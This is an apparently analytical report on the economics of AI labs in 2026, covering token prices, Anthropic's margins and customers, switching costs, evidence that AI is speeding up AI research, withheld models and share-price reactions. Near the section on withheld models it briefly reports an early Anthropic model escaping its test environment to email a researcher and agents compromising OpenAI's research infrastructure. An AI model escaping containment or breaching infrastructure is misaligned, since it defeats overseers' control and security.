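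List prices, which don't depend on usage, show no clear growth in the premium for closed models. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models in OpenRouter's catalog, found that closed models' list prices were typically 5.6 times as high as open-weight ones. Its best estimate was that the gap had widened by about 20% a year since 2023, but the data were also consistent with a yearly fall of 23% or a rise of 86%.

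The premium looks much smaller between models of similar ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored three points below Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in October, and Hürriyet Daily News reported that it cost half as much. Twice the price is still a substantial premium, and customers may be paying it for reliability, support or a supplier outside China as well as for capability. The larger average premiums mostly come from comparing different kinds of models doing different kinds of work.

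### How fast prices are falling

The price of a fixed level of AI capability has fallen steeply. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reported that it fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. According to Morningstar figures reported by Hürriyet Daily News, processing the same amount of text at the same level of performance cost $17 at the end of 2024 and 50 cents in November 2026, which means the price halved about every four and a half months.

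The price of a given class of model falls more slowly than the price of a given level of capability, because the models in each class keep improving. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimated that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models. At that rate, a customer who always buys the current mid-range model pays about 36% less per token each year and gets a more capable model.

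OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80% in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Anthropic had also planned to raise the price of Claude Sonnet 5 from $2 to $3 per million input tokens on September 1, but canceled the increase three weeks beforehand. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* describes this as part of a wider pattern, in which prices are falling for cheap and mid-range models but holding steady or falling more slowly for the most capable ones.

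A price per token doesn't always show what a job costs. gotnerfed's *Silent AI vendor changes, week ending 2026-09-27* (2026) listed the release of Opus 5.5 as a 40% cost reduction. That could be consistent with a 20% cut in the price per token if the new model also needed a quarter fewer tokens for the same work, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* explains that new, more difficult tasks often need longer reasoning and more steps, which can raise the cost of a job. The lab pays for that computing each time, so it can't spread the cost over more customers as it does with training.

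The average price that OpenRouter's customers pay fell by 84% between early January and late November, but cheaper new models caused little of the drop. 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) gives OpenRouter's estimate of what contributed most.

| Cause of the fall in average price | Contribution |
|---|---|
| More reuse of stored input (caching) | 33 |
| Customers moving to open-weight models | 28 |
| A larger share of input tokens, which cost less than output | 16 |
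| New models launching at lower prices | 3 |

凤凰网 treats these figures as percentages of the fall, while Zhang describes the last one as 3 percentage points out of the 84. Caching is the largest cause under either reading.

Caching matters because most tokens now come from agents, programs that call a model many times to finish one job. At each step, an agent resends its instructions, files and earlier results. OpenRouter found that the average agent request in October contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. A cache stores the work the model has already done on the repeated text, and customers pay about an eighth as much for cached input as for new input.

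The share of agents' input that was cached rose from 55% to 91% in a year. If 99% of an agent's tokens are input and each output token costs 28 times as much as a cached one, this change cuts the average price per token by about 57%, even if list prices stay the same. Caching also reduces the computing the lab has to do, so its profit need not fall nearly as much.

Closed labs rarely change the price of an existing model. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) recorded the list prices of 421 models daily for 90 days and counted 732 changes, 97% of them on open-weight models. Almost half of the open-weight models changed price at least once, compared with 6% of the closed ones. Many companies can run the same open-weight model and compete on price, while a closed model usually has a single price list. A closed model that falls behind therefore tends to lose customers before its price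 drops.

### When more use makes up for lower prices

If a lab cuts its price by a fraction c, use has to grow to 1/(1 − c) times its old level for revenue to stay the same. Use has to grow even more to keep gross profit the same, because each extra token costs money to process. The last column assumes that the cost of processing a token stays at 30% of the old price.

| Price cut | Use needed to keep revenue | Use needed to keep gross profit |
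|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 3.5 times |
| 80% | 5 times | impossible |
| 90% | 10 times | impossible |

With an 80% price cut, the lab would lose money on every token. If its costs fell as fast as its price, the last two columns would be the same, so the lab's efficiency matters as much as customer demand.

Demand has so far grown enough to outweigh any fall in prices. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier. Khan, a Morningstar analyst, told Hürriyet Daily News that even a 90% price cut would not shrink total spending on AI as long as use keeps growing at its current pace.

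The latest marketplace data are less encouraging. Elasticity is the percentage by which use grows for each 1% fall in price, so a price cut raises spending only if elasticity is above 1. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) puts elasticity on OpenRouter at 5.5 in the second quarter, 1.6 in the third, and 1.2 in the fourth quarter up to mid-November. Halving the price raises spending by about 52% at an elasticity of 1.6, but by only about 15% at 1.2.

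In the most recent four weeks of that data, paid use rose 39% while spending stayed flat, so the average price fell 28%.

These elasticities don't show what would happen if a lab cut its prices. Use of AI grew partly because models improved and agents became practical, and some of that growth would have come at the old prices. The average price also fell partly because customers chose cheaper models. Still, developers on this platform were doing much more with AI by November without paying more for it. OpenRouter suggests that businesses may have started to manage their AI costs more urgently.

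In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) had reported similar resistance among larger companies. Anthropic had just passed OpenAI in the number of business customers, according to data from the payments company Ramp, but the article warned that these customers could become a weakness if they pushed back against the cost.

### How quickly revenue moves to new models

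More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' account of the prospectus. Customers on OpenRouter move to new models even faster, with 84% of tokens in November going to models less than three months old.

These figures imply a half-life for a model's share of sales. Suppose new models arrive steadily and each loses half its share every h weeks. Models younger than T weeks then account for a share of 1 − 2^(−T/h). Anthropic's 80% in 26 weeks gives a half-life of about 11 weeks, and OpenRouter's 84% in 13 weeks gives about five. Anthropic's half-life is close to the three months implied by the estimate that a model version loses 94% of its market share in a year.

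Anthropic told investors that each new version of Claude had boosted its sales, which fits the view that customers pay for capability. But the 80% figure is weaker evidence for that view than it seems. Anthropic releases models so often that many customers would be using a recent one even if Anthropic had no competitors. Revenue by model age also doesn't distinguish customers moving from one Claude model to the next from those who have just switched from OpenAI.

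If Anthropic stopped releasing models, it probably wouldn't lose half its revenue in 11 weeks, because much of the decline in each model's sales comes from customers switching to Anthropic's newer models. But its customers are used to frequent upgrades, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow." It also told investors that substantially all its revenue comes from AI, so it would have less to fall back on in a slump than Google did.

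Customers don't necessarily buy the most capable model. Zhang reports that only two of the ten highest-ranked models on Artificial Analysis's index, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, had more than 1% of OpenRouter's tokens in November. The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* describes developers' declining interest in the most advanced models.

Token shares exaggerate this effect, because a model with 1% of tokens and ten times the average price would take 10% of spending. Even so, the popularity of Opus over more powerful models suggests that many customers want a near-frontier model at a moderate price. A lab can make money from these customers without having the most powerful model, but so can any rival that gets equally close to the frontier.

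### What counts as the cost of a sale

If customers could easily replace Claude with something cheaper, competition should push Anthropic's price down toward the cost of serving them. Its gross margin is therefore useful evidence of pricing power, but estimates for 2026 run from about 44% to 85%, depending on which costs they include.

For the first nine months of the year, Anthropic reported revenue of $33.2 billion and a cost of revenue of $4.8 billion, for a margin of about 85%. Nicolas cites an analyst who arrived at about 65% by also counting as costs the payments to cloud partners and the computing used by people who don't pay. These added costs come to roughly $6.8 billion.

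Amazon and Google sell Claude to their own cloud customers. Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company, which keeps $20, and Anthropic spends $15 on computing. If Anthropic records the $100 as revenue and the $20 as a selling expense, its gross margin is 85%. If it counts the $20 as part of the cost of the sale, its gross margin is 65%, though its profit is the same.

A company can reasonably treat the cost of serving free users as marketing, since some of them later subscribe. But if it has to keep offering free use because its rivals do, it can't easily cut that cost.

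Before the public filing, PitchBook used data on Anthropic's computing to estimate a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter. Counting all computing as a cost of revenue would give a similar margin, since computing took 55% of revenue in the first half. But computing in those six months cost almost twice as much as the total cost of revenue for nine months, so most of it must appear elsewhere in the accounts, probably under research.

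| Costs counted | Gross margin |
|---|---|
| Cost of revenue as Anthropic reports it | about 85% |
| Also cloud partners' fees and computing for free users | about 65% |
| All computing, including research and training (first half) | about 45% |

Gross margin normally excludes training costs because a company can sell a finished model many times. But for a company that earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, training is closer to a running cost. The 85% figure is the best guide to what the company earns from an extra sale to a direct customer, and the 45% figure is a better guide to what remains after it pays to stay competitive.

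All three margins are far above zero, so Anthropic isn't selling at the cost of computing, though the chip shortage may account for part of the margins. After its other expenses, Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion for the nine months, according to Sacra. Damodaran's estimate of more than $8 billion for the first half alone seems to include financing costs, which an operating loss excludes.

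### Who pays Anthropic

Anthropic depends heavily on large customers. In the year to September 30, about 11,900 customers who had each paid at least $100,000 accounted for 74% of its revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers paid the rest, an average of roughly $230 each.

Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none provided more than 10%. That is about $8.3 billion, or an average of $1.7 billion each. Buyers of that size can negotiate discounts and easily afford engineers to make their products work with several companies' models. If one of average size moved half its work elsewhere, Anthropic would lose about 2.5% of its revenue.

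These figures come from Sacra's summary of the prospectus, which also puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%. At that rate, a group of customers that paid $100 a year earlier now pays about $900, even after subtracting those who left. If that rate applied to all of Anthropic's sales, customers from a year earlier would account for about three quarters of third-quarter revenue.

A company losing large numbers of customers could hardly have a figure this high. But growth in existing customers' spending may reflect their increased use of AI more than their loyalty. A business that used only Claude in 2025 might now spend nine times as much on it and even more on its competitors.

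### Switching costs and second suppliers

A company that moves to another model has to rewrite instructions, repeat tests and security reviews, and retrain staff. Suppose this costs $500,000 for a customer that spends $2.2 million a year, and a rival offers an equally good model at half the price. The customer saves $1.1 million a year and recovers the cost of switching in under six months. But if its old supplier matches the lower price after three months, the customer will have saved only $275,000, which is less than it spent on switching.

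Frequent changes in which lab has the best model may discourage customers from switching, because a buyer who expects its current supplier to catch up in a few weeks has little reason to pay for a move. This would give each leading lab some profit even without a lead. Customers still have a reason to switch to rivals that stay cheaper for years, as the makers of open-weight models have.

Caching is a smaller obstacle to changing models. When an agent changes models halfway through a job, the new model must process the whole history at the full input price. At the average prices on OpenRouter, this one-time cost is about 3.5% of the input bill for a typical agent conversation of 112 turns. Developers can avoid it by changing models between jobs.

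Many developers already spread their work among suppliers. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* found that heavily used applications sent requests to more than 30 models on average, and that users of open-weight models had no loyalty to particular labs. Routing software makes switching models easy, though customers still have to check that a new model does the job well.

The closed labs' shares change quickly when switching is this easy. In Zhang's comparison of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on OpenRouter, Anthropic had 68% of the four companies' combined total in June. By September it had 40%, and OpenAI had 39% with GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 then brought Anthropic back to 52%. In November, Gemini 4 Neon raised Google from 19% to 34% in two weeks.

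Anthropic's total revenue has not shown similar swings. Its growth slowed in the third quarter but remained positive. Large customers with their own contracts probably switch more slowly than developers on a marketplace. Nicolas also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, both leading labs, now receive 86% of corporate spending on AI, up from 67% a year ago.

Customers also pay for qualities other than intelligence. Zhang reports that 50 companies offer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through OpenRouter, at prices from $0.0064 to $0.107 per million tokens, a difference of about 17 times for the same model. Some of the difference reflects speed, reliability and how much input each company can cache. Accounts that require suppliers not to keep their data now make up 22% of spending on OpenRouter, up from 9% a year earlier. Both leading labs and companies that have never trained a model can earn money from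 these services.

Businesses seem reluctant to commit to one supplier for long. Michael Levine, the finance chief of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, told Axios that "you can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space" because a competitor could suddenly jump ahead.

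## Whether AI that does AI research widens the lead

Rivals have usually caught up with a new model within months, so an investor who expects one lab to stay ahead for years needs a reason to think this will change. The best reason is that AI has started to do AI research. A lab with a better model can do research faster and so build a still better model, and each round could leave its rivals further behind. The endpoint of this process is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help.

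Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to close this loop. Its *When AI builds itself* says that the company already delegates a growing share of its development work to AI, and that the trend points to recursive self-improvement "given enough compute." It adds that this outcome is not inevitable.

### What the argument needs

AI that does AI research widens a lead only if it speeds up research as a whole, not just the parts that are easy to automate. Its ability to make discoveries also has to improve faster than the remaining discoveries get harder to find. The lab needs enough computing power to test its ideas, and it has to keep rivals from getting its discoveries, or equally good research tools, soon afterward.

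Research groups such as Forethought and Epoch AI describe the returns to research with a number, r, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so that doubling the software's efficiency gives the lab twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last one, but twice as many researchers are working on it, so the time it takes is multiplied by 2^(1/r)/2.

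| r | Effort compared with the previous doubling | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 12 months | 14.3 months | 17 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.25 | 1.7 times | 12 months | 10.4 months | 9.1 months |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months |

If r is above 1, progress speeds up even if the lab buys no more chips. Below 1, AI systems that do research still make discoveries, but each doubling takes longer than the one before unless the lab buys more chips.

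A high r can turn a small lead in efficiency into a large one. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, the fifth takes only three months. A lab that is three months ahead of an otherwise identical rival starts a quarter of a doubling ahead. By the fifth doubling, its software is twice as efficient as the rival's, though it is still only three months ahead. Software cannot become infinitely efficient, so the process would have to stop somewhere, and the rival would then catch up.

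Partial automation has a much weaker effect. If coding takes up half of a research project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project takes 55% as long as before, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding could only double the pace. Readers raised this problem in comments on a note by Kwa, who works at METR, about how much Anthropic's researchers gain from AI. One reader reported that his team could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

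Experiments can hold research back in the same way. Suppose the speed of research depends equally on labor and computing power, so that multiplying either one by some amount multiplies the speed by the square root of that amount. A lab that gets ten times as much labor from AI, with the same chips, would then progress about 3.2 times as fast. It would gain much less if every new idea needed a large training run.

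### Anthropic's record

METR has published the most detailed outside study of such a speed-up. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

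Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR calculated that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They now rise about 29 points a year, up from about 15.

Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If METR includes models from all developers, the figure is 1.4. METR says this lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, in which case its true speed-up would be smaller than 1.9, or that other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

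METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. If the 80% estimate is right, AI help alone would have raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times its earlier pace. That is already a substantial effect, although people still do much of the work.

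The acceleration is hard to see from outside the companies. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the scores of public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger class of model, with the same pace of progress before and after. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fits well. The difference matters because rivals can copy a one-time jump by training a larger model, whereas a faster pace keeps adding to the lead.

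The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raised a more serious objection to the self-improvement explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*: OpenAI's rate of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, long before AI agents could help much with research. Epoch AI had linked that earlier acceleration to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Anthropic had no such speedup in 2024, but its rate of progress doubled in late 2025. Each lab therefore sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have adopted the same methods later.

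This would also help explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers, since some of them had sped up earlier. METR thinks causes other than AI help probably contributed in late 2025. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI only for the current period, and outsiders can't check that judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

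Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." If that is the real reason, Anthropic believes rivals could use what METR saw, and its advantage depends partly on secrecy. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, but the analysis behind that finding is redacted.

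In August, Anthropic wrote in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic was less certain and called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded 2, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Using figures from that version, METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

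It isn't clear which way Anthropic's interests would bias its account. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company invited METR in while it was preparing to list its shares, and evidence of self-improvement should appeal to investors. But the same evidence gives governments a reason to intervene, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. METR takes no payment from the companies it studies, though they give it free use of their models.

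### OpenAI's and Google's records

OpenAI measures the speed-up by counting what its researchers do with agents. *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August agents were working the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in OpenAI's research organization. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that it had far more computing power by then, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

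To estimate how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them, OpenAI had an AI system classify the outcomes. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Researchers had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning.

The November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. The results were uneven, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of complex coding jobs for the software that serves models to users.

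Doubling an agent's success rate can more than double the time it saves a researcher. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the agent succeeds 23% of the time, the researcher spends an average of 2.8 hours per task, a saving of only 6%. At 46%, the average falls to 2.1 hours, a saving of 29%. The saving grows so much because the agent has to succeed about 17% of the time to make up for the time spent checking.

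These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the progress if researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, and overstates it if they have learned which tasks suit an agent. Neither figure measures how much faster OpenAI's models improve as a result. OpenAI expects the overall pace to rise by less than these measures do, because the tasks that agents can't do will become the bottleneck.

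Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, according to Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. But in November, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

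Both statements could be true. Research tends to get harder as the easy ideas run out, so a lab might need more and more help from AI just to keep its pace. Google may also have gained more from AI after it compiled the October figures. But the interview remark about "a major factor" is much weaker evidence than a measured index, which showed no acceleration.

### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

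Labs build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Labs then use reinforcement learning and other methods to train it to solve problems and follow instructions. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen.

loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

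A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so this model's perplexity is 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower loss and lower perplexity are better.

On November 22, OpenAI published pretraining loss results for models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis of 13 models, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. If a model gave each correct token a 50% chance, its successor a year later would give it about 51% at the old rate and about 58% at the new rate.

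Scaling laws suggest the opposite, because each further cut in loss normally takes a larger increase in computing power than the last. Something else must have changed, and AI help with research is one possible cause. *gw's Shortform* (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation that fits the dates. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of human research at once. It also had a lot of unused room to train larger models. If gw is right, the loss should stop falling so quickly once OpenAI has finished applying that research.

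The record covers less than a year since the change, and the measurement has problems. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) it adopted with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the switch could raise the loss per token without the model getting worse. That would hide some of the progress before 2026 and exaggerate the change afterward. OpenAI's sample of code is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement.

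Even an accurate loss curve is a poor guide to what a finished model can do. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so doesn't affect that loss. For the same reason, OpenAI's models improved greatly in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 while their pretraining loss hardly changed.

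The reverse may be happening now. OpenAI's loss has broken sharply from its old trend, but neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR shows the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers suggested an explanation on December 5: the mismatch could arise because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. METR calls this a hypothesis and says it reviewed it less thoroughly than its usual research. Whatever the explanation, a loss that falls seven times as fast doesn't mean that OpenAI's products are improving seven times as fast.

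Investors also can't use the loss to see who is ahead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's curve on December 4. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows loss falling over time at both companies, but different tokenizers and test data make the levels hard to compare.

### Whether the gaps grow

If every leading lab speeds up by the same proportion, each stays the same number of months behind the next, though the capability gap grows. The single-leader claim holds only if being in front makes a lab speed up more than its closest rivals do.

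METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a lead helps. Suppose AI made Anthropic's research 1.7 times as fast over a year in which its models gained 29 points. If the effect built up evenly, each 5-point gain made research about 10% faster. A lab 5 points ahead of a rival would then gain about 0.7 points on it each quarter. If the rival closes 30% of the gap each quarter by copying, it recovers 1.5 points, so the gap still shrinks.

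On these assumptions, the lead would grow only if the rival copied less than about 14% of the gap each quarter, or if the lead made research more than about 20% faster. The estimate depends on METR's uncertain 80% figure and would change if AI took over the work that people still do. Still, it shows that a lab can speed up its own research considerably without widening its lead.

Google's return to near the front with Gemini 4 Argon also suggests that self-improvement does not yet decide who leads. If it did, Google should have been falling further behind, because it had reported no significant speed-up from AI while its two rivals were reporting large ones. One good model is limited evidence, however.

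Leading labs also sell their research tools to everyone else. Suppose all labs would improve by 14 points a year without AI help. The leader works twice as fast with its best internal model, and a follower works 1.7 times as fast with the best model it can buy. The leader then gains 4.2 points a year on the follower, before counting any copying. If the follower had no AI help, the leader would gain 14. A lab could refuse to sell to rivals, but those rivals could still use another lab's model or an open-weight one that is a few months older.

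People who follow the labs closely disagree about which lab benefits most. In an exchange on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, one writer expected that Anthropic was getting a larger speed-up than OpenAI because its best internal models were more useful for engineering. Another replied that OpenAI's public models were better at difficult engineering and mathematics, while Claude's advantage was working longer on routine tasks.

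Computing power may separate the leading AI companies from their followers more than from one another. By October the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, four times as much as in mid-August. If 300 researchers at another company each used that much for 250 working days, it would cost $180 million, compared with Moonshot AI's annual recurring revenue of a little over $200 million in May.

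Moonshot wouldn't pay list prices to run its own models, so its real cost would be much lower. But it would need chips for those agents and for the experiments they propose, and in July it already had too few to serve its customers. If AI replaces much of the human labor in research, a company with few chips can rely less on clever staff to keep up. Self-improvement would then strengthen the top-tier claim, even if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google kept overtaking one another.

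### Models that labs keep to themselves

All the leading labs have models that outsiders can't use. METR's chart of Anthropic's progress includes several, and OpenAI's loss data include an internal model that scores better than GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of these models will be released after a few months of ordinary testing, but labs hold others back because they consider them dangerous.

In April, Fred Talks (2026) carried an article by Kai Williams on Anthropic's decision not to release its latest model. An early version had escaped from the closed environment where Anthropic was testing it and emailed a safety researcher. Axios reported in November that some staff at AI companies thought their strongest models were unsafe to release.

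A lab's unreleased model can be better than its own products without being better than its rivals' unreleased models. Suppose one lab sells a model that scores 174 and has an unreleased one that scores 182, while its rival sells one that scores 172. The first lab leads by 2 points in public. If the rival's best internal model scores 174, the first lab's private lead is 8 points. If the rival's best internal model scores 184, the first lab is behind by 2. Outsiders can't tell which is true without both companies' internal scores on the same tests.

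Withholding a model can lengthen a lab's technical lead because rivals can't distill its answers or study how it behaves. If rivals need two months to match a model once it is public, releasing it immediately gives the lab a two-month lead. Holding it back for three months extends the lead to five months, but the lab still sells the model without competition for only two. If a rival independently reaches the same level four months after the lab does, the lab gets one month of exclusive sales.

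The lab also gives up revenue while it waits. Anthropic took in about $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter. If a new model would raise that by 10%, delaying it three months would cost $1.7 billion in sales, or about $1.2 billion in gross profit at a 70% margin. Anthropic could recover some of this by using the chips for research. A company that has to pay for computing contracts out of current sales can't forgo those sales for long, however valuable the research.

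A model too dangerous to sell may also be difficult to use inside the lab. On July 20, after agents had compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure, the company shut down part of its training system and then restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In August it found early signs that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and restricted where researchers could run it. Over the following week, the computing power its reinforcement learning work used for Astra-class models fell by another 59%.

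OpenAI's researchers made up for about 85% of the decline by moving that computing power to other models. The restrictions therefore hardly reduced total computing, but they pushed research toward weaker models. If safety rules become stricter as models become more capable, the leader will face them first, and a follower with a less capable model may be able to work more freely.

The leading labs are also discussing limits that would apply to all of them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using pretraining loss to help set shared safety standards, even though publishing it shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. Each lab would commit not to cross a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki had already said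 in September that he hoped the industry would slow down.

A common limit would make the leader wait while its followers caught up. But a limit on loss wouldn't stop a lab from improving its models through reinforcement learning or developing better training methods while it waited, two problems Anthropic has raised. A lab that used the time well could move ahead again as soon as it was allowed to cross the limit.

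## What market prices reveal about investors' beliefs

Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November 19, 2026, so anyone can see how investors respond to news about the company. Their trades are useful evidence because investors risk money on their opinions. But a share price combines beliefs about the size of the AI market, the profit a lab will keep and the length of its lead, which are hard to separate.

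### From a price change to a belief

Suppose a share will be worth $200 if a lab's lead lasts and $50 if it doesn't. A price of $125 then implies a 50% chance that the lead lasts. If a rival releases a surprisingly good model and the price falls to $110, the implied chance drops to 40%. These estimates depend on the two assumed values. If the share would still be worth $100 without the lead, the same fall in price lowers the implied chance from 25% to 10%.

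The method works only if the news is a surprise, because the price already reflects what investors expect. It also fails if other important news arrives at the same time.

Finally, the price has to move freely, so pessimists must be able to trade as easily as optimists. Someone who doesn't own a share can bet against it by borrowing one, selling it, and buying it back later, which is called short selling. The economist Edward Miller argued in 1977 that optimists set the price when short selling is difficult. Short selling a private company's shares is nearly impossible, and their price may not change for months.

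Researchers who study price reactions, in what they call event studies, first remove the effect of the wider market.

abnormal return = actual return − β × market return

Here β is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%.

### The DeepSeek shock

On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost $589 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell about 1.5%. If Nvidia's shares tend to move twice as much as the market (a β of 2), the market's fall accounts for 3 percentage points of the drop and news about Nvidia accounts for the other 14, or about $485 billion.

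Investors were reacting to R1, DeepSeek's cheaply trained reasoning model. But DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier and had published the training cost of its base model in December. Many more investors heard about R1 over the weekend, when DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's US download chart. An event study that looked only at the release date would have missed most of the reaction.

Other companies' shares help to show what investors feared.

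| Company | Main connection to AI | Change on January 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Vistra | Electricity for data centers | −28% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −17% |
| Broadcom | Custom AI chips and networking | −17% |
| Alphabet (Google) | Its own models and cloud business | −4% |
| Microsoft | Cloud business and a large stake in OpenAI | −2% |
| Meta | Open-weight models | +2% |

Shares of chip and power suppliers fell far more than those of companies that build models. Investors seem to have worried mainly that AI would need less computing than they had thought.

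Doubting demand for chips is different from doubting a lab's lead. Nvidia sells to both leading labs and their followers, so it would have lost little if DeepSeek had ended OpenAI's lead without reducing demand for chips. OpenAI and Anthropic were private and had no daily share price. Microsoft's shares were the closest thing to a listed stake in OpenAI, and they barely fell.

Nvidia's shares regained about 9% the next day. They reached a record high in late June, and in July Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion. InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal article, links the recovery in American technology shares to large new investments that OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced afterward. The recovery therefore doesn't prove that the sellers misread the news they had in January.

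Investors in the labs themselves were not put off for long. By early April they had valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at $61.5 billion.

### Kimi K3 and other releases

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 caused a similar fall. South Korean and Taiwanese share indexes closed more than 6% lower on July 17 and Japan's market closed 4% lower, according to ChinaTechNews' *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026). InternetUA reports that an index of chip companies lost about 10% that week. Chip shares had already been volatile, so the release may not have caused the whole decline.

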